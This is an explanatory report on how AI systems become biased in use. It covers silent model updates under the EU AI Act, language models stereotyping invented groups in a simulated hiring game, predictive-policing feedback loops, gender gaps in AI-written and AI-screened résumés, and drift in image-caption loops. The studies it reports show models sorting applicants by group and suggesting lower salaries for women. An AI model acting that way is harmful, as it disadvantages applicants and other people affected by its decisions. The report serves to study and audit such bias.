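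The European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk systems to assess them before use and monitor them for as long as they are used. High-risk systems include hiring tools but not venture screening. If a high-risk system relies on another company's general-purpose model, that other company controls the model. As Facchini reads the Act, it sets no notice period for changes to the underlying model, so the supplier has to monitor a system whose model can change without warning.

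The GSA's 2026 terms for US government contracts come closer to addressing the problem, because they require vendors to report when a change materially increases bias, rather than on a fixed schedule. But a vendor has to measure bias before and after an update to know whether it must report it, and the result depends on the measure. DeepSeek's successor would look less biased than the original when measured by how much money funded founders received, but far more biased when measured by which founders got funded.

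Facchini proposes that every answer should state which model produced it, and that a retirement notice or redirect should trigger a new audit. This would catch replacements like Google's, but it would not have caught the change in Claude Fable 5.1, whose reported name stayed the same. Facchini also suggests auditing a provider's successive models as a class. Such an audit could establish that a preference for elite universities is likely to persist, but applying a legal test such as the four-fifths rule requires measuring the gap in the system an employer is using.

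Companies that depend on a rented model can also keep a fixed set of test cases and run it regularly, even when no one has announced a change. This can be quick, since Claude's 5,400 requests in October took little more than an hour. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers avoids unannounced changes, but it has to decide for itself when to update and test again.

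## Models that learn from their own decisions

A model can become biased during use even if its weights stay fixed. An AI agent often keeps a history of its earlier decisions and their results, and that history influences its next decision. But the history includes results only for the people who were chosen, so it doesn't show how a rejected job applicant would have performed or whether a refused borrower would have repaid.

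### How one early failure becomes permanent

Suppose two employers hire from groups A and B, whose members all have an 80% chance of doing well. Each employer starts by hiring one person from each group. After that, the first always hires from the group with the better success rate so far. The second does the same, but gives every fourth job to the group with the worse record. At both employers, A's recruits would succeed, succeed, fail, succeed, fail, succeed and succeed, in that order, while B's first recruit would fail and the next two would succeed.

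| Job | First employer hires | Record of A | Record of B | Second employer hires | Record of A | Record of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, succeeds | 1 of 1 | – | A, succeeds | 1 of 1 | – |
| 2 | B, fails | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | B, fails | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| 3 | A, succeeds | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | A, succeeds | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 |
| 4 | A, fails | 2 of 3 | 0 of 1 | B, succeeds | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
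| 5 | A, succeeds | 3 of 4 | 0 of 1 | A, fails | 2 of 3 | 1 of 2 |
| 6 | A, fails | 3 of 5 | 0 of 1 | A, succeeds | 3 of 4 | 1 of 2 |
| 7 | A, succeeds | 4 of 6 | 0 of 1 | A, fails | 3 of 5 | 1 of 2 |
| 8 | A, succeeds | 5 of 7 | 0 of 1 | B, succeeds | 3 of 5 | 2 of 3 |

The first employer will never hire from B again. B's success rate will stay at zero without another hire, and A's will always be higher because A has had at least one success. The second employer now has a better record for B than for A, so it will give B the next job. Both employers have had five successes in eight hires, so the first has done no worse by excluding B and has no reason to suspect a mistake.

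If the first two hires come from different groups and each has an 80% chance of succeeding, one will succeed and the other will fail 32% of the time.

Psychologists describe the choice between repeating what worked and trying something else as a trade-off between exploitation and exploration. In *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration*, Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022) connected this trade-off with stereotypes about groups that do not differ.

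### Four invented groups

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, tested whether the same thing happens with language models. The team, from Princeton University and the University of Chicago, adapted a game psychologists had designed for people. The player advises the mayor of a fictional city on 40 hires. Each round has one vacancy and four applicants, one from each of four groups called Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. The player picks one, learns whether that person was a good fit, and earns a point if so. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success at every job, but the player doesn't know this.

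The 20 jobs fall into four types, according to whether people associate them with warmth and with competence. Doctors rank high on both and janitors low on both, while lawyers are in the competent but cold type and childcare aides in the warm but less competent one. The researchers measured how strongly a player sorted the groups into these types:

stratification index = 2 − average over the groups of *H*, where *H* = −Σ *q* log₂ *q*

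Here *q* is the share of a group's hires that went to each job type. The index is 0 when a group's hires are spread evenly over the four types (*H* = 2) and 2 when they all go to one type (*H* = 0). A group with seven hires in one type, two in another and one in a third scores 0.84. Random choices score about 0.25 because each group gets only about ten jobs, so chance makes the split uneven.

Wu and colleagues had each of 16 models from six developers play 30 games with each style of prompt. They compared the results with those of 200 people who had played the same version.

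| Player | Stratification index |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, writing out its reasoning | 0.89 |
| Average of the leading models | 1.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

Within each family, newer and larger models sorted more. Claude Sonnet 4's index was over eight times that of the older Claude 3 Haiku when both answered directly. The models with the fairest answers on BBQ, a test that asks which of two people fits a description, tended to sort most in the game. A good score on single questions is therefore no evidence that a model will be fair over a long series of decisions. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

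The effect of reasoning is less clear than that of a model's generation. OpenAI's o3, which reasons before it answers, sorted the most, but Claude Sonnet 4 came close without reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, was about average. Asking the other models to write out their reasoning usually reduced the sorting slightly, often by too little to be statistically significant.

### Learned or already there?

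If the models had associated "Tufa" with doctors from the start, they would have given the Tufa the same jobs in every game. In most cases, the pattern changed from game to game about as much as it did among people, so the models must have picked it up from early results. When the researchers replaced the invented groups with White, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants and used jobs with matching stereotypes, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted applicants by group about as strongly. But the pattern was much the same each time, so it came mostly from existing stereotypes.

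Claude Sonnet 4 is a partial exception. When it answered directly, its pattern was about as consistent between games as the patterns with real ethnic groups. Wu and colleagues checked for prior associations by giving models single vacancies with no history and pooling 400 of these choices. Claude's index was 0.23. Random choice would score only about 0.02 over 400 choices, because the unevenness mostly averages out. Wu and colleagues judged 0.23 low because they compared it with 0.25, the score for random choice in a game of 40 hires. Claude probably had some leanings about the names before the game began, so not all of its 1.79 should count as newly learned bias.

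The high success rate also encouraged the models to settle on a group early, because repeating the first choice seldom fails when nine in ten recruits succeed. When the researchers cut the rate to 10%, most first choices failed and the models tried other groups more often. Llama 4 Maverick's index was then only 0.31 with written reasoning, but still 1.23 when it answered directly. GPT-4o chose almost at random at the 10% rate, but its index rose to between 0.60 and 0.82 with more realistic success rates, which differed from job to job.

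In another version, the groups really did differ. For each type of job, one group succeeded 90% of the time and the others 85%, 80% and 75%. After 40 hires, GPT-4o and Gemini named the best group correctly 26.3% of the time, barely better than guessing, and 80 hires did not help. Reliably distinguishing a 90% success rate from a 75% one takes roughly a hundred recruits from each group, and 40 hires include only about ten for each type of job, so even a model that explored perfectly would have struggled. Wu and colleagues treat the result as a failure to explore, but a stronger criticism is that the models acted on differences they had too little evidence to detect.

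### What reduced the sorting

Making the models' answers more random had little effect. A setting called *temperature* controls how often a model picks a less likely word, and raising it to 1.5 made a statistically significant difference in only one of the four models tested. This may be because the models were already nearly certain. If a model chooses one of two groups 99.9% of the time at the normal temperature of 1, a temperature of 1.5 lowers that only to about 99%.

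Asking the models to be fair, or telling them that the city valued diversity, helped some of them but not reliably. A bonus worked much better. For each hire, the mayor added 1/(1 + *n*) points, where *n* is the number of people from the same group already hired for that type of job. The first Tufa hired for a type of job earned one extra point, the second half a point, and the third a third of a point. With this bonus, almost all the models sorted less than random choice would, although Gemini still sorted.

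The bonus rewards almost exactly what the index measures, so this result mainly confirms that models follow a clear incentive. The bonus doesn't make them better at judging applicants, and Wu and colleagues found that it lowers the number of successful hires if each group really is best at one type of job. An employer who used it with real ethnic groups would also be choosing people partly by ethnicity, which discrimination law in many countries restricts.

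Giving the models information about individuals is a more practical remedy. In a second scenario, the models assigned refugees to Canadian cities, and they again sorted strongly by ethnicity when given only each person's ethnic group. Adding age and education lowered the index by 0.70 on average, while adding hair colour and the shape of a tattoo lowered it by 0.42. But the index measures only sorting by ethnicity, so some models may have begun sorting by age or education instead.

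The simulated experiment differs from real hiring in two ways that probably exaggerate the effect. Its applicants have no listed qualifications, so a model can only use the group name to choose between them. The model also receives the result of each hire immediately, whereas an employer may wait months to learn whether a recruit is any good, but slow feedback also leaves a false impression uncorrected for longer.

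### Police patrols

Researchers described the same loop years earlier in predictive policing, where software uses past crime records to decide where officers should patrol. Officers record crimes in the places they patrol, and the software learns from those records.

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, applied a published version of the algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial forecasting tool, to police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. They compared its forecasts with estimates of drug use based on a national health survey. Estimated drug use was spread across the city, but recorded drug crimes were concentrated in poorer, mostly non-white neighbourhoods, and the algorithm would have sent patrols there. It would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, although the survey suggested that the two groups used drugs at similar rates. Lum and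 Isaac then assumed that extra patrols would raise the number of crimes recorded in the targeted places by 20%. When they added these crimes to the algorithm's data, it became steadily more confident that crime would occur in the same places.

The study used real police records and survey data but simulated the patrols and the extra crimes, so it shows what the algorithm would do with such data rather than what happened to Oakland's residents.

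*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2018) explains the loop with a mathematical model. An urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, marked A or B for the neighbourhood where it was recorded. Each day the police draw a ball, patrol the neighbourhood marked on it and put the ball back. If they discover a crime, they add another ball with the same mark.

Let *p* be the share of A balls, and let *a* and *b* be the chances that a patrol discovers a crime in A and in B. The average number of balls added per day is:

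- for A: *p* × *a*
- for B: (1 − *p*) × *b*

If *a* is larger than *b*, A's share of new balls is always higher than its current share, so its share keeps growing and in the long run nearly all patrols go to A. Any difference in the discovery rates, even 11% against 10%, is enough to cause this runaway allocation. If the rates are exactly equal, the share settles at a level that depends on early luck. If there is one ball of each kind at the start, every final share from 0% to 100% is equally likely, so two identical neighbourhoods can end up with very different levels of policing.

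The correction gives less weight to discoveries in the area police were more likely to visit. After a discovery in A, it adds a ball only with probability 1 − *p*, and after one in B only with probability *p*. The average number of balls added is then *p*(1 − *p*)*a* for A and *p*(1 − *p*)*b* for B, a ratio of *a* to *b*. If patrols discover a crime on 20% of visits to A and 10% of visits to B, A's share approaches 100% without the correction but settles at two thirds with it, in line with the discovery rates.

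Crimes that residents report also weaken the loop, because they enter the records regardless of where police patrol. If residents in the example report crimes at the same rates of 20% and 10% a day, and the police add a ball for every report, A's share settles at 73% without any correction, which is much closer to two thirds but still too high.

The correction works only if the police keep visiting both neighbourhoods at least occasionally, just as the second employer kept giving some jobs to the group with the worse record. If they stop visiting B, they will have no discoveries there to adjust. The correction also can't fix bias in the record of each visit. If officers stop people in A for conduct they would ignore in B, *a* will be too high, and the corrected urn will reproduce the error.

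### Résumés that one model writes and another reads

Bias can also build up when one model's output becomes another's input, even if neither learns from results. This setup is now common in hiring, where applicants use language models to write their résumés and employers use them to screen applications.

*Automating inequality?*, a study published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on 16 November 2026, tested both steps. Six language models wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations in the United States, 60 per model for each occupation. The instructions varied only the applicant's sex. Models then scored the résumés and suggested salaries. The six models that wrote the résumés included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1 (Antipov, 2026, *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*).

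The first difference arose when the résumés were written. Women's résumés more often stressed friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties, which seldom lead to promotion. Even after the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references to sex, a separate program could still identify the applicant's sex 81% of the time. An employer who deletes names before screening would therefore leave in much of the evidence of an applicant's sex.

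The screening also added a difference that varied by occupation. Women scored about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where fewer than 10% of workers are women, and higher by a similar amount where more than 80% are. The average across occupations was close to zero, so an overall audit would have missed both gaps, as pooled figures did with pymetrics. Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School thinks this cancellation explains why earlier studies contradicted each other. In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), he recommends auditing such systems separately for each occupation.

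Both steps contributed to the gap. The models sometimes scored the same résumé differently when the researchers changed only the stated sex, and the wording of the résumés also affected the scores. In a simulated first round of selection for the occupations with the fewest women, women were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to get through. A small gap in scores can have this effect because many applicants are close to the threshold. If half of all applicants pass and the scores follow a bell curve, lowering one group's scores by 0.12 standard deviations is enough to produce a difference of this size.

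Suggested salaries averaged 1.6% lower for women, or about $79 a month on a salary of $5,000, when the input indicated the applicant's sex. This is much smaller than the real pay gap between men and women, but it could still matter to an applicant who takes the figure as neutral advice and asks for less. The result depended on how the input indicated sex. When the researchers used only first names, five of the six models still suggested less for women in occupations with large pay gaps, but GPT-5.4 suggested more, according to Antipov.

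Instructions did not correct the bias well here either. Telling the models to be neutral changed almost nothing, and telling them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%, far more than the original gap. Giving the models more detail about education and experience made the résumés more alike, but the difference in screening remained.

Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) notes that the researchers did not follow real applicants or employers. In practice, people edit what a model writes, and recruiters may overrule the scores. Some applicants write their own résumés, so they avoid the gender bias in AI-written résumés but may still face it in screening.

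A chain of models can also change who gets chosen without favouring either sex. In *Resume optimization with large language models disrupts candidate rankings in recruitment*, Pappalardo (2026) used real résumés and job advertisements from before ChatGPT. Three models rewrote each résumé to suit an advertisement, and software ranked the results by their similarity to it. A single rewrite replaced more than half of the top five candidates in a pool of 20. Between 37% and 74% of the rewritten sentences contained something the original didn't support. Removing the unsupported content undid nearly all of the apparent improvement, but more than a third of the original top five still lost their places. Pappalardo did not compare groups of applicants, so it is unknown whether the reshuffling hurts some groups more than others.

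### Pictures that drift

Longer exchanges give a bias more chances to grow. Flint et al. (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that interaction between language models can magnify individual models' biases, produce new ones or reverse the models' preferences. The triage teams showed some of the same effects on a small scale.

In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026) studied two models working in a loop. One draws a picture from a description, and the other describes the picture in at most 60 words. The first model then draws a new picture from that description, and the loop repeats until the descriptions or pictures hardly change. Some loops began with a photograph and others with a short prompt such as "a person feeling happy". As the loops ran,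 the people in the pictures tended to look younger, and in pictures of emotions they also tended to look more female. The researchers judged age and sex from appearance because generated people have no actual age or sex.

A simple calculation shows how such a drift can arise without either model seeing any results. Suppose the description leaves out the person's sex half the time, and the drawing model then draws a woman 70% of the time. If *w* is the share of women in one round of pictures, the share in the next is:

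0.5 × *w* + 0.5 × 70%

Starting from 50%, the share rises to 60%, then 65%, then 67.5%, and approaches 70%. It would end up there from any starting point, so a balanced set of photographs does not prevent the shift. Unlike the patrols in the urn model, which go to an extreme, the share levels off at the drawing model's own default.

Omissions of this kind are likely in the experiment, because the describing model was instructed to describe only the activity or emotion. An operator could preserve more of the original picture by requiring every description to state the person's apparent age and sex, but the model would have to guess both from appearance, and any consistent error would pass into the next picture.
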